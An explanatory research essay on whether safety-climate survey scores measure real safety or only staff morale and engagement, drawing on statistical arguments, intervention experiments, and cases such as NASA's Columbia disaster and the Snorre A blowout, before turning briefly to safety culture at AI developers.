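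The Organizational and Safety Climate Inventory, which Silva and colleagues developed in Portugal, looks like a good way to separate the two. Its questions cover the same four themes (support, goals, innovation and rules) for the company in general and for safety. For example, an analyst could compare how strongly a company values teamwork with how strongly it values support for safety.

Platania, Paolillo and Silva (2021), in *The Italian Validation of OSCI*, tested an Italian version of the questionnaire with 745 employees in 29 work groups, and then with another 471 in 13 groups. An overall factor above four narrower ones fitted the general questions best, and the same structure fitted the safety questions best. However, they tested the two sets of questions in separate models and applied the Fornell-Larcker criterion only to pairs of factors within the same set. They therefore checked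 whether safety practices differed from safety values, but not whether safety climate differed from organisational climate.

The two halves also overlap in content. Five of the 30 statements about organisational climate mention safety, including one about working "in accordance with the safety rules".

The published correlations also don't establish whether the inventory separates safety from general opinions, because at least some of them must be wrong. In the first sample, the overall score for organisational climate is supposed to be the average of its four parts, but its reported correlations with them are only 0.28 to 0.46. Given how closely the parts correlate with one another, all four figures should be above 0.6. The inventory's design is still useful, but analysts would have to test both halves in one model, without the overlapping statements, to answer the question.

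### Do bifactor models fit too easily?

A common objection is that bifactor models fit almost any survey well, including surveys with no meaningful general factor, because they have many parameters to adjust. For 18 statements on three topics, a model with three correlated factors estimates 18 loadings and three correlations, while a bifactor model estimates 36 loadings. The extra loadings may fit quirks of the sample or careless answers. For example, if some respondents agree with every statement without reading it, scores on all the statements will rise together and look like a general factor.

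Defenders can reply that the reason to use a bifactor model here is to estimate how much of the variation in safety scores is shared with answers on other topics, not to get the best fit. A simpler model that fits slightly worse doesn't provide that estimate. Analysts can also guard against overfitting by estimating the loadings from half of the respondents and testing them on the other half. They can use attention checks to remove people who agree with everything.

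This is a good but partial reply, because a split that holds up in new data could still be misleading. Adding topics to the questionnaire or removing them changes what counts as general, and careless or generous answering may be just as common in the second half of the sample as in the first. The percentages are best treated as describing one questionnaire used with one group of people.

### Does the general factor contain information about safety?

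If 27% of a score is safety-specific, the rest can still be relevant to safety, provided the general factor reflects something real, such as good management.

In *Digging Deeper into the Shared Variance among Safety-related Climates*, Hutchinson, Andel and Spector (2018) combined questions about three kinds of climate: safety, preventing violence, and civility between colleagues. The three had similar relationships with workplace hazards and their effects on employees, and the analysis suggested that a general factor underlying them all might be the reason. The researchers then wrote a ten-statement questionnaire to measure this factor. It was related to hazards and employee outcomes at least as strongly as the specialised questionnaires were.

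If the general factor were only noise or politeness, a questionnaire designed to measure it should have done worse. Hutchinson and colleagues concluded that companies may gain no measurable benefit from promoting one of these climates over the others. But all three climates concern harm to employees, so what they share may well be a general concern for employees' safety. A general factor shared by safety and job satisfaction could be quite different. If employees reported the hazards, those with a low opinion of their employer might also have rated both climate and hazards worse.

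The hypothetical teams from earlier show how much depends on what the general factor is. Their safety and morale scores correlated at 0.6, either because of a halo effect or because good management improved both. Suppose an analyst could remove the shared part from the safety score perfectly:

| Reason for the correlation | Original safety score's correlation with real safety | Correlation after removing the shared part |
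|---|---|---|
| Halo | 0.63 | 1 |
| Good management | 1 | 0.63 |

Removing the variance that the two scores share makes the safety score more accurate if a halo effect caused the correlation, but less accurate if good management raised both safety and morale. Analysts can't determine which happened by improving the factor model.

Analysts can report the safety score both with and without the general factor. If one team scores higher than another on both versions, their ranking doesn't depend on which version is used. If the ranking changes, analysts need evidence from outside the survey, such as records of what each team did after a safety test went badly.

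## Do safety scores reveal anything that engagement scores do not?

Suppose many hospital wards have equally engaged staff but different safety scores. If the wards with higher safety scores tend to have fewer injuries over the following year, then safety scores contain useful information that engagement scores lack. Psychologists use the term incremental validity for how much a score improves a prediction already made from other scores.

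Researchers have also run experiments in which they got supervisors to take safety more seriously, then checked whether safety scores rose. If the scores rose while morale stayed the same, they couldn't be measuring morale alone.

Safety scores seem to respond to real changes in safety. It is harder to say whether they provide much information beyond engagement scores, because few researchers have measured both alongside an independent measure of safety.

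### Truck drivers

Zohar, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Testing extrinsic and intrinsic motivation as explanatory variables*, compared the two scores as predictors. They studied long-haul truck drivers, who work alone, so they used each driver's own perception of the safety climate instead of a group average. They proposed that a good safety climate gives drivers an external reason to be careful, because they expect the company to support or reward caution, while engagement gives them an internal reason, because they care about the work itself.

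Both safety climate and engagement predicted how safely the drivers behaved, and their behaviour predicted later road injuries. The injuries happened after the drivers had answered, so they can't have made the answers more negative.

Engagement made less difference to behaviour among drivers who reported a good safety climate than among those who reported a poor one. Zohar and colleagues concluded that strong external reasons to be safe weaken the effect of internal ones. If so, a company that neglects safety depends much more on its staff caring about their work than a company that insists on safety does.

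A single opinion of the company could also produce this pattern, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that safety climate and engagement are different things. Suppose drivers behave more safely the better they think of their employer, until they follow every rule and can't improve. Drivers with high safety scores would mostly be at that point already, so their engagement scores would add little information about their behaviour. Among drivers with low safety scores, a high engagement score would indicate that the driver's opinion was better than his safety score suggested. Analysts can check for this by allowing the effect of each score to level off and seeing whether the interaction remains.

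### Engagement predicts accidents too

Gallup's *The Relationship Between Engagement at Work and Organizational Outcomes* compares engagement with 11 business outcomes across more than 100,000 teams in 347 organisations. *The Best Ways to Keep Hospital Patients Safe*, by Witters, Harter and colleagues, reports that in earlier Gallup research, engaged employees were less likely than disengaged ones to have accidents at work. Gallup sells the engagement survey behind these findings, and the article advises hospitals to raise engagement to protect patients, so the company benefits if engagement looks important. The accident finding is still plausible, because people who are absorbed in their work probably pay more attention to it.

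Accident records are less useful for telling safety scores apart from engagement scores if morale also predicts injuries. Beus and colleagues found that groups with poor safety climates tend to have more injuries later. If morale predicts injuries, we would expect that result whether safety scores measure morale or the priority given to safety.

Witters and colleagues also describe a study at Loma Linda University Medical Center in California, where the same workgroups answered Gallup's engagement survey and a widely used questionnaire about patient safety culture over several years. Gallup then added the number of compensation claims that staff had made for injuries at work, a measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Workgroups with high engagement and no claims scored 15% higher on patient safety culture than those with low engagement and some claims.

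The 15% figure compares the best combination with the worst, so it doesn't show how much engagement and claims each contributed. But Witters and colleagues report that the effects were additive and that the two together had a much larger effect than either alone. They conclude that hospitals should work on both.

If claims and safety culture scores are related among groups with similar engagement, then the safety questionnaire probably contained some information about injuries that Gallup's own survey missed. Gallup doesn't draw this conclusion, and it is tentative, because an injury may lead colleagues to rate safety lower afterwards.

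### How much a safety score could add

In a hypothetical survey, safety scores (S) and engagement scores (E) correlate at 0.70, which is about the highest figure from the Johns Hopkins hospital units. Safety scores correlate at 0.40 with how safely people behave (B), and engagement scores at 0.35. Engagement alone therefore explains 0.35², or about 12%, of the variation in behaviour. For both scores together, the share is:

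(*r*<sub>SB</sub>² + *r*<sub>EB</sub>² − 2 × *r*<sub>SB</sub> × *r*<sub>EB</sub> × *r*<sub>SE</sub>) ÷ (1 − *r*<sub>SE</sub>²)

= (0.160 + 0.1225 − 0.196) ÷ 0.51 = 0.170

Adding the safety score raises the explained share from 12.3% to 17.0%, an increment of 4.7 percentage points. Repeating the calculation the other way round gives the amount that only engagement explains:

| Source of the prediction | Share of variation in behaviour |
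|---|---|
| Either score would do | 11.3% |
| Only the safety score | 4.7% |
| Only the engagement score | 1.0% |
| Total | 17.0% |

An employer that already runs an engagement survey would therefore have most of the safety survey's predictive information. But 4.7 points can still matter. If two equally engaged people have safety scores one standard deviation apart, we would expect their behaviour to differ by about 0.30 standard deviations.

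Safety scores add information only if they predict behaviour better than their overlap with engagement scores would imply. That overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.25 (0.70 × 0.35) between safety scores and behaviour. A reported correlation of 0.25 might therefore be statistically significant and look encouraging, even though safety scores would add nothing to what engagement scores already predict.

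A real gain in prediction from adding safety scores can be hard to detect. In Hahn and Murphy's analysis of nuclear workers, for example, adding safety scores to mood, job involvement and several other variables didn't significantly improve the prediction of injuries.

### Noise can create an increment

Even a clear gain in prediction from adding safety scores to engagement scores may be an illusion. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) explains why with an example. More people drown in swimming pools on days when shops sell more ice cream, because hot weather increases both swimming and ice cream sales. Once we account for temperature, ice cream sales should no longer help predict drownings.

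Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and drownings, but ice cream did not cause drowning. Sales and drownings correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of only 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33, which was still statistically significant. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, ice cream sales appeared to predict drowning "over and above" heat 92% of the time.

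The ratings were too noisy to remove the whole effect of temperature, so ice cream sales captured the rest. In the same way, if the engagement survey is noisy, a safety score can capture the effect of morale that the survey misses.

All three correlations in the worked example could arise even if the two questionnaires measured exactly the same thing, perhaps a general opinion of the employer. That opinion would have to correlate with safe behaviour at 0.45, and the questionnaires would need reliabilities of 0.80 for safety and 0.61 for engagement. The 4.7 points would then mean only that the safety questionnaire measured that opinion more reliably.

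Whether the increment is real therefore depends on the two reliabilities. Correcting the same three correlations for noise gives quite different answers:

| Reliability of safety score | Reliability of engagement score | Explained by engagement alone | Added by safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.3% | 4.7 points |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 14.4% | 3.9 points |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 17.5% | 2.5 points |
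| 0.80 | 0.61 | 20.0% | 0 points |

The first row shows the ordinary calculation, which assumes that neither questionnaire contains any noise. The second row assumes two good questionnaires, and most of the increment remains.

A reliability of 0.61 would be poor for a long questionnaire but not for a short one. Westfall and Yarkoni point out that if six similar statements have a combined reliability of 0.8, each statement has a reliability of about 0.4. By the same formula, two of them together would reach about 0.57. So if a company controls for engagement using only two questions added to a long safety survey, the safety score will probably look more distinct from engagement than it is.

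Surveying more people makes this problem worse, because the small false increment is more likely to be statistically significant in a larger sample. Westfall and Yarkoni considered two questionnaires that measure the same thing, each with a respectable reliability of 0.8, when that thing correlates at 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 respondents, the chance that both questionnaires will appear to make separate, significant contributions is already more than 65%, and it approaches 100% as the sample grows.

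The finding that safety climate and engagement each help predict behaviour, as they did among the truck drivers, is weak evidence that the two measures differ unless the analysis allows for measurement error. Researchers still commonly treat such findings as evidence that two measures are distinct.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the noise from how people answer individual statements and adjust the prediction for it. They tried this on 604 adults who had completed two rival personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things, such as borrowing money or playing chess. Three traits, including extraversion, are supposed to be the same in both questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, the two versions of each trait often seemed to predict behaviour independently, but they almost never did once the models accounted for noise. Some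 traits that are supposed to differ between the questionnaires still made separate contributions, so the method didn't erase every difference.

If analysts have only a total score for each questionnaire, they can't estimate the noise this way. Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis with a range of assumed reliabilities, much as in the table above, and checking whether the conclusion changes.

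These models don't remove a halo effect, and they can't fix a study in which employees report their own behaviour. In such a study, the safety score might predict reported behaviour better than the engagement score does just because the safety survey and the behaviour questions are both about safety.

### Getting supervisors to talk about safety

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because the researcher knows what changed. Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers. Researchers measured this by interviewing workers at random times about their latest conversation with the supervisor. The supervisors' own managers saw the same information and used it to communicate that safety was a high priority.

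Zohar and Luria (2003) report in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* that the share of conversations that touched on safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. In the 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback, minor injuries fell and safety climate scores rose. Nothing changed in the 18 control groups. Zohar also found a lasting change in how many workers wore earplugs, which makes it hard to argue that they had merely become more positive about everything.

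The safety scores rose when safety improved. But Zohar reports only injuries, earplug use and safety climate, not morale. Workers may well have enjoyed the extra attention from their supervisors, which could have raised engagement scores by the same amount. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether safety scores reveal anything that engagement scores do not.

Zohar and Luria repeated the approach in three more companies, including an oil refinery with 121 workers. The safety climate questionnaire there included a statement about whether the supervisor praises people for following the safety rules. The experiment was meant to change almost exactly that behavior, so a rise in the score would probably come at least partly from workers accurately reporting the change. But a worker whose supervisor has started to praise him may also like his job more.

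### An experiment with outside inspectors

*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) came closer to testing whether other opinions change too. The researchers worked with 26 teams at a heavy manufacturing company and randomly chose 13 supervisors to receive feedback. One of them was about to retire and refused, so they replaced his team with another. Students phoned workers at random times and asked how much importance the supervisor had given to safety, speed and teamwork in their last conversation. Each of the 13 supervisors then saw his own results in two private sessions, six weeks apart, and set goals for himself.

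Workers filled in questionnaires several weeks before and after the experiment. Two outside safety consultants, who didn't know which teams were in which group, also inspected every team's work area. The last column of the table below shows how much more the feedback teams changed than the control teams, in standard deviations of the scores before the experiment.

| Measure | Feedback teams | Control teams | Difference in change |
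|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 | 0.7 |
| Teamwork | 2.92 to 3.44 | 2.67 to 2.71 | 0.6 |
| Workload | 2.75 to 2.37 | 2.73 to 2.64 | −0.4 |
| Self-reported safe behaviour | 2.81 to 3.20 | 2.75 to 2.93 | 0.3 |
| Supervisor watches for mistakes | 2.78 to 2.81 | 2.79 to 2.77 | 0.1 |
| Inspectors' rating (out of 10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 | 1.6 |

Relative to the usual spread of scores, the inspectors saw a larger improvement than the workers did, so the rise in the safety score can't have come only from workers feeling good. Control workers got the same phone calls and their safety climate scores barely changed, so being asked about safety doesn't explain the rise either.

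But teamwork scores, which came from questions such as whether the team shares information, rose almost as much as safety scores. A sceptic could say that workers had become happier with their team and supervisor in general. However, the supervisors also got feedback about teamwork and may have improved it, in which case workers were again describing what had happened. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it deliberately targeted safety and teamwork together.

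Ratings of whether the supervisor watches for mistakes hardly changed, which is slight evidence against the idea that a general good feeling raised all the ratings. The evidence is only slight because workers may not agree that this is a good quality. Some probably see a supervisor who looks out for rule violations as careful, and others see him as a nuisance.

Zohar and Polachek didn't measure job satisfaction or engagement. Since the workers also reported a lighter workload and better communication, their morale may well have improved, but we can't tell whether it rose more or less than their safety scores.

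The inspections allow a rough test of prediction using an outcome that workers don't report themselves. Before the experiment, inspectors' ratings correlated about equally with safety climate (0.28 in the feedback group and 0.33 in the control group) and teamwork (0.29 and 0.30). Afterwards, they correlated more strongly with safety climate (0.34 and 0.36) than with teamwork (0.21 and 0.25). By the formula from the worked example, safety climate would have added about 3 or 4 percentage points to teamwork before the experiment and about 7 afterwards.

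This suggests that safety scores reflect something about hazards that a more general question about the team misses. But teamwork isn't the same as morale, and with only 13 teams in each group, any of these correlations could be far from the true value. At least one other figure in the article must be wrong, since it reports the feedback group's first average rating for teamwork messages as 0.77 on a scale that starts at 1.

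### General or safety-specific leadership training

If safety scores mostly reflect whether people have a good boss, training managers to be better bosses should raise the scores as much as training them to promote safety. Training managers to promote safety is based on a 2002 argument by Barling and colleagues that inspiring leadership focused on safety would predict safety outcomes better than inspiring leadership in general (described in Nguyen et al., 2022).

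In *Safety leadership*, Mullen and Kelloway (2009) randomly assigned 54 leaders from 21 long-term care organisations to general leadership training, safety-specific leadership training or a control group with no training. They also surveyed 115 of the leaders' employees. *Leading to Safety* (Kelloway, 2010), a set of slides about the research, describes the training as a half-day workshop, with a follow-up survey three months later.

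Kelloway reports that the safety-specific workshop did the most to improve managers' attitudes to safety, their intention to promote it and their confidence that they could. Mullen and Kelloway found that training had significant effects on safety climate among employees and on how far employees saw their manager as a safety leader.

The comparison between the two workshops matters most for separating safety from morale. A significant effect across the three groups can arise because both workshops worked better than no training, even if they worked equally well. Safety scores would have to rise clearly more after the safety workshop than after the other one to show that they respond to more than generally good leadership. With 115 employees split across three groups, the study could easily have missed a real, moderate difference between the workshops.

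All the employee outcomes that Mullen and Kelloway list are about safety: perceptions of leadership and climate, participation in safety activities, rule-following, safety-related events and injuries. They did not assess job satisfaction or engagement, so even a clear lead for safety training over general training would not show whether the two affect morale differently. The strongest evidence against a sceptic would be that safety training raised safety scores more than morale, while general training raised morale more than safety scores. A few questions about job satisfaction in the same survey would have made that test possible.

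The trial also gives limited evidence that the change in safety scores had practical consequences. Kelloway claims improvements in safety events and injuries in a set of slides, but Mullen and Kelloway's summary of the published study reports significant effects among employees only for leadership and climate. The slides also list a larger sample, 84 managers and 648 employees, so they may describe the sample at a different stage.

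### The experiment that would help most

Few studies have tried to change safety climate. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, list only eight earlier studies that tried to change employees' perceptions of safety climate and related outcomes. In their own experiment, with 520 health care employees in five organisations, the intervention group ended with higher safety climate and behaviour scores than the control group. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, includes 11 studies of attempts to change safety climate or norms, only two of them randomised.

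The experiments described here show that safety scores can rise when an organisation gives safety more priority. A pure measure of morale might not rise as readily. Because the experiments all tried to improve safety, they can't show whether the scores would also rise if morale improved and safety did not.

A company could test that by giving randomly chosen teams the extra holiday imagined earlier. If their safety scores rose while inspections and incident records stayed the same, that would be direct evidence that morale can inflate the scores. Witters and colleagues make a related claim in Gallup's advice to hospitals, that engagement programmes can raise patient safety culture as well as engagement. But such programmes encourage teams to fix whatever bothers them at work, which on a hospital ward may well include hazards to patients. If safety scores rose afterwards, the hospital would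 still need to find out whether its patients were safer.

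## Can staff believe in the mission while safety is weak?

Staff can believe in the mission while safety is weak, and NASA is the best-documented example. It is less clear how often this happens, or whether devotion to a mission leads staff to overrate safety. Researchers have mostly studied the related question of whether people who strongly identify with their employer will do wrong on its behalf.

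### Devoted but exhausted

An engineer can believe in the mission while exhausted, or be cheerful without caring about it. An engagement survey would mostly measure mood, even if it included one question about the mission, as Gallup's does.

Devotion may even lower morale. *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of how strong attachment to an employer can do harm, describes people who come to rely almost entirely on belonging to the organisation to meet their needs. They are prone to overwork, and some research links strong attachment to conflict between work and family.

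If the staff who believe most in the mission are also the most tired, a safety score could still partly measure that belief even after an analyst removes the effect of engagement.

### Organisational identification

Mission enthusiasm is closely related to organisational identification, the feeling of being at one with an organisation and defining oneself partly as a member of it. In 1992, Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth published a six-statement questionnaire to measure it, which they gave to former students of a college. People rate how much they agree, for example, that criticism of the organisation feels like a personal insult and that its successes are their own.

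Findings about identification with an employer apply only partly to enthusiasm for its mission. A researcher may think that making AI safe is vital but see her employer as merely the place where she currently works on it. Her colleague may take every hostile news story about the company personally without caring much about its purpose. Identification and mission enthusiasm overlap most in the belief that this organisation is the right one to pursue the mission.

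This could easily affect a safety score, though it doesn't have to. Suppose a survey asks whether managers take shortcuts when a deadline approaches. An employee who feels insulted when outsiders criticise the company may be reluctant to criticise it herself, even anonymously. She may have seen several shortcuts and prefer not to say so. This differs from a halo effect, in which she would sincerely believe that there were none.

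### Doing wrong for the company's sake

Umphress and Bingham (2011) use the term unethical pro-organisational behaviour for unethical acts that employees commit to benefit their organisation, its members or both. Researchers usually measure it by asking people whether they would do things such as hide damaging information from the public. *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors’ work attitudes, behaviors, and performance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes it as "extra-role behavior", which also includes staying late to help a colleague.

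Umphress and Bingham suggest that identification leads to such acts through "neutralization", in which people overlook the moral side of what they are doing. An engineer who leaves a worrying test result out of a presentation might think of it as keeping the message clear.

In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) predicted that people who identify strongly with their organisation would act unethically on its behalf more often, and that the link would be stronger among those who believe in repaying good treatment. Two field studies supported the prediction about repayment. This is a slight concern for a company with high morale, because staff who are treated generously have something to repay.

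Luan, Zhao and colleagues later pooled 67 sets of such results, covering 20,957 people, in *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*. They found that organisational identification was among the antecedents of UPB. The term "antecedent" suggests that identification comes before the behaviour, but correlations alone can't establish that.

*The role of self-interest in unethical pro-organizational behavior* (2024), another meta-analysis, gives a reason to be cautious about blaming devotion when people do wrong for their employer. It compares two explanations: that they want to help the employer, and that they want to help themselves. Ignoring sign, the behaviour's average correlation was 0.09 with qualities linked to the first explanation and 0.33 with qualities linked to the second. Squared, these correspond to less than 1% and about 11% of the variation in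 the behaviour. Each average covers several qualities, so the correlation with identification with the employer itself may be higher or lower.

Belief in the mission and self-interest are hard to separate when staff own shares. An employee who hides a bad test result may be protecting the mission, her savings or both. Bingham, in BYU News' *Why employees do bad things*, called Enron "a classic example of a high-functioning, high-mission, strong-values organization". Enron was an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The fraud made some executives very rich, so self-interest could explain it at least as well as belief in the mission.

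Staff could also behave this way when answering a safety survey. If they know that a regulator will read the results, they can easily help the company by exaggerating slightly.

### When devotion raises the score and weakens scrutiny

Identification with an organisation might make it less safe as well as raising its score, whereas a halo effect would only raise the score. *Where there is light, there is dark* cites a 1998 paper by Dukerich and colleagues, who thought that over-identified people may suppress feelings of dissent. If loyal staff stop questioning test results, problems stay hidden, and their loyalty also leads them to rate the company highly.

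A small model gives an idea of how much damage this could do. Let *T* be the priority a team really gives to safety and *I* its identification with the company, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the team's safety score is 0.77*I* + 0.63*T*, the same weights as in the halo example. If *r* is the correlation between identification and real safety, then:

correlation of the score with real safety = (0.63 + 0.77*r*) ÷ √(1 + 0.98*r*)

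| Effect of identification on scrutiny | *r* | Correlation of the score with real safety |
|---|---|---|
| Devoted staff question more | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| No effect | 0 | 0.63 |
| Devoted staff question less | −0.3 | 0.48 |
| Devoted staff question much less | −0.5 | 0.34 |

With these weights, safer teams would get lower scores only if *r* fell below −0.82, which seems unlikely. But at *r* = −0.5, the score shares only about 12% of its variation with real safety, compared with 40% if identification has no effect on scrutiny.

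The first row is also plausible, because somebody who believes in the mission has more to lose from a disaster and so more reason to object to a bad test result. Umphress and her co-authors evidently didn't think identification was bad overall, since they advised managers to keep encouraging it, according to *Professor*, a news story by the Utah broadcaster KSL. NASA offers some evidence for both possibilities.

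### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch and opened a hole in the heat protection. The investigation took nearly seven months and included more than 200 formal interviews. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident" as the foam.

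The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a NASA workforce with an unusually strong sense of purpose. In the 1960s, staff felt they were part of a historic struggle, and the moon landings left them with an image of the agency as a "perfect place". According to the board, managers trying to preserve this image lost their ability to accept criticism and rejected the advice of one outside panel after another. This is quite close to what we would expect from research on identification.

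NASA officials also thought well of their agency's safety, telling the board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem". The board found that this "did not reflect reality", and that safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without supporting evidence. The briefing is an example of insiders describing their safety culture too favourably, though it came from officials rather than a staff survey.

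Still, the board thought that safety practices on the shop floor were effective. A technician who said that NASA took safety seriously might have been right about everyday workplace hazards, such as falls from ladders, but wrong about the danger that foam posed to the shuttle.

A year after the accident, NASA hired a consulting firm, Behavioral Science Technology (BST), to survey its staff at all 11 locations. About 45% of NASA's own employees replied. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) compares their answers with those from 222 other organisations:

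| What the questions were about | NASA's percentile |
|---|---|
| Speaking up to co-workers about safety | 98 |
| Reporting incidents and deviations | 97 |
| How much the organisation values safety | 78 |
| Raising safety matters with superiors | 62 |
| Whether the organisation cares about its staff | 46 |

The top two rows are evidence that staff can be devoted to the mission and still speak up. None of the survey's scales measured devotion to the mission, but in interviews with more than 120 people BST found "a strong sense of dedication and commitment to the Agency's work". The same workforce reported being unusually willing to challenge colleagues and report problems, but less comfortable raising safety matters with their superiors, who had the most power to act.

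Government Executive's *Earth to Managers* (2004) put this more strongly, reporting that staff "still are afraid to speak up about safety". That is hard to reconcile with the average answer on this scale, about 3.8 out of 5 and above the median organisation. But frightened people may not have replied. The 2.6% of respondents who did not name their unit gave lower scores on every scale. After some group interviews, people waited until the others had gone before talking about barriers to communication, or left written notes.

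BST concluded that NASA "has not yet created a culture that is fully supportive of safety". Yet NASA scored higher on safety climate than roughly three-quarters of the comparison organisations. The shuttle programme, which had lost a crew a year earlier, tied for the highest safety climate score among 18 NASA programmes.

Staff may have been describing a real improvement, since safety had received much attention after the accident. BST argued that climate changes quickly after an accident while the underlying culture changes slowly. NASA had not surveyed the whole agency's culture for many years, so nobody can check what the scores would have been before the Columbia accident. Some of the more specific answers were less flattering. BST found that staff clearly believed tight budgets compromised safety.

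BST also found that people were strongly committed to their technical work but not to NASA, because they did not feel respected or appreciated. Yet NASA came top of a 2003 ranking of the best places to work in the federal government. That ranking compared NASA only with other federal agencies, and it covered things such as teamwork and how well people's skills matched the mission. A company could therefore get quite different results for morale depending on which survey it used.

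NASA locations where staff felt more valued also tended to have higher safety scores. Across the 11 locations, BST's published averages imply a correlation of 0.76 between feeling that the agency cares about its staff and believing that it values safety (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.93). The correlation with being able to raise safety matters with superiors was lower, at 0.50, and with so few locations it could easily be due to chance. BST thought that people who feel cared for think better of the organisation's safety values and become more willing to raise concerns. However, a halo effect, in which a good overall opinion of NASA leads staff to rate it higher on specific questions, would produce the same figures.

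NASA's case doesn't show that devotion caused the weak safety. The board also blamed shrinking budgets, a launch schedule tied to the construction of the space station, and safety offices funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. A workforce with no interest in space might have made the same mistakes under those conditions.

### A favourable survey before the Snorre A blowout

On 28 November 2004, the Norwegian oil company Statoil lost control of a gas well under Snorre A, a platform in the North Sea. *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) describes it as a near-disaster and credits the crew's imagination with preventing a worse outcome. According to the company history site Equinor Industriminne, 35 people stayed on board to fight the blowout after a helicopter had taken the emergency response team away, which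 is strong evidence that they cared.

Snorre A's staff answered a safety culture survey the year before the blowout there. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the results with two investigations of the blowout to see whether the survey had predictive value. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) reports that he found the survey pointed in the opposite direction from the investigators' findings.

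Statoil later commissioned a deeper analysis of the causes. Statoil's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) reports that work on the platform had not been systematic or planned for the long term, that staff did not understand risky operations well enough, and that "professional objections and critical questions have not been sufficiently welcomed". At a minimum, a safety culture survey should detect that last problem.

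One innocent explanation for the mismatch is that the survey may have been accurate in 2003 but out of date by the end of 2004. Statoil had taken over the field from Norsk Hydro in January 2003, and in its analysis, Statoil blamed reorganisation for confusion about who was responsible for what.

The investigators also knew that a blowout had happened. Statoil reviewed other parts of its organisation and found no similar weaknesses, but nobody reviewed those parts knowing that a disaster had happened there. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, a 2015 paper on Norwegian petroleum regulation, warns that investigators who settle on culture as the explanation may stop looking for other causes too early.

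Loyalty to the platform might also explain the good scores, but this is a guess, because neither Antonsen's abstract nor Statoil's analysis mentions any measure of identification, morale or belief in the company's purpose.

### A helicopter squadron that scored well

Boskeljon-Horst and her co-authors add their own case from the Dutch air force. In 2013, 31 of a helicopter squadron's 76 members completed a safety culture survey. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor while taxiing.

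The squadron's members had chosen between descriptions of how people behave, rather than rating statements from 1 to 5. The researchers had ranked these descriptions from the least to the most mature safety culture, but presented them in random order. On one question about breaking rules, 63% chose the most mature description, in which crews are trusted to recognise when a regulation doesn't suit the situation. The accident investigators then found that the crew had departed from rules and procedures several times, and that this had led to the accident.

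Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that the survey was predictive, if at all, only when its findings were reversed. But the squadron's members had said that crews used their own judgement about rules, and the crew then did so. Their answers were arguably accurate, and the mistake was to score them as a sign of maturity.

The researchers also focused on the most common answer to each question, which obscured a worrying result. On a second question about rules, 45% of respondents said that crews could break them only for safety reasons, but 32% chose a description in which people broke them for operational advantage and management didn't always keep its word.

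On another topic, whether crews had the authority to make decisions about safety, the survey and the investigation agreed. The researchers used judgement to match the investigators' findings to the survey's descriptions, and one collision with a light post is a weak test.

### How often does this happen?

NASA, Snorre A and the squadron all attracted attention because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often safety is weak despite a devoted workforce or a good score. Accidents at organisations with good scores would be common even if the scores were useful. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 oil platforms have good safety scores and a 1% yearly risk of a serious accident, while the other 200 have poor scores and a 4% risk. Each group would have about eight accidents a year, so half of all accidents would happen on platforms with good scores, even though each of those platforms had a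 quarter of the risk of a platform with a poor score.

Estimating how often enthusiasm for the mission coexists with weak safety would require measuring both at many organisations, including those where nothing had gone wrong. Researchers are a long way from having such data. Steijn (2024) notes that even the simpler question of whether safety culture is related to safety performance has no definitive answer, and that some comparisons give conflicting results.

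The Columbia investigators compared NASA with organisations that had better safety records, including the US Navy's nuclear submarine programmes. People in those programmes presumably believe in their mission too, and the investigators found a strong safety culture there. The difference they emphasised was that the people who could waive a safety requirement in the Navy were not the ones responsible for the budget and schedule, which has nothing to do with how devoted staff were.

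## What is known about safety scores and morale at AI developers?

Very little is known. As of early December 2026, no frontier AI developer appears to have published a staff survey that measures safety culture, with or without a measure of morale. Some developers may run such surveys without publishing the results, since the European Union's Code of Practice lists anonymous staff surveys as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

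Outsiders have to rely on grades based on documents, a few surveys of uncertain coverage, and what staff say when they sign letters, resign or talk to journalists. These sources don't show how safety scores correlate with morale, but they do suggest several problems that could make a survey misleading at an AI developer and that matter less in a hospital or a fire department.

### Grades based on documents

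The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The institute also sent the companies a 34-item questionnaire, with 16 items about whistleblowing policies. Five companies replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

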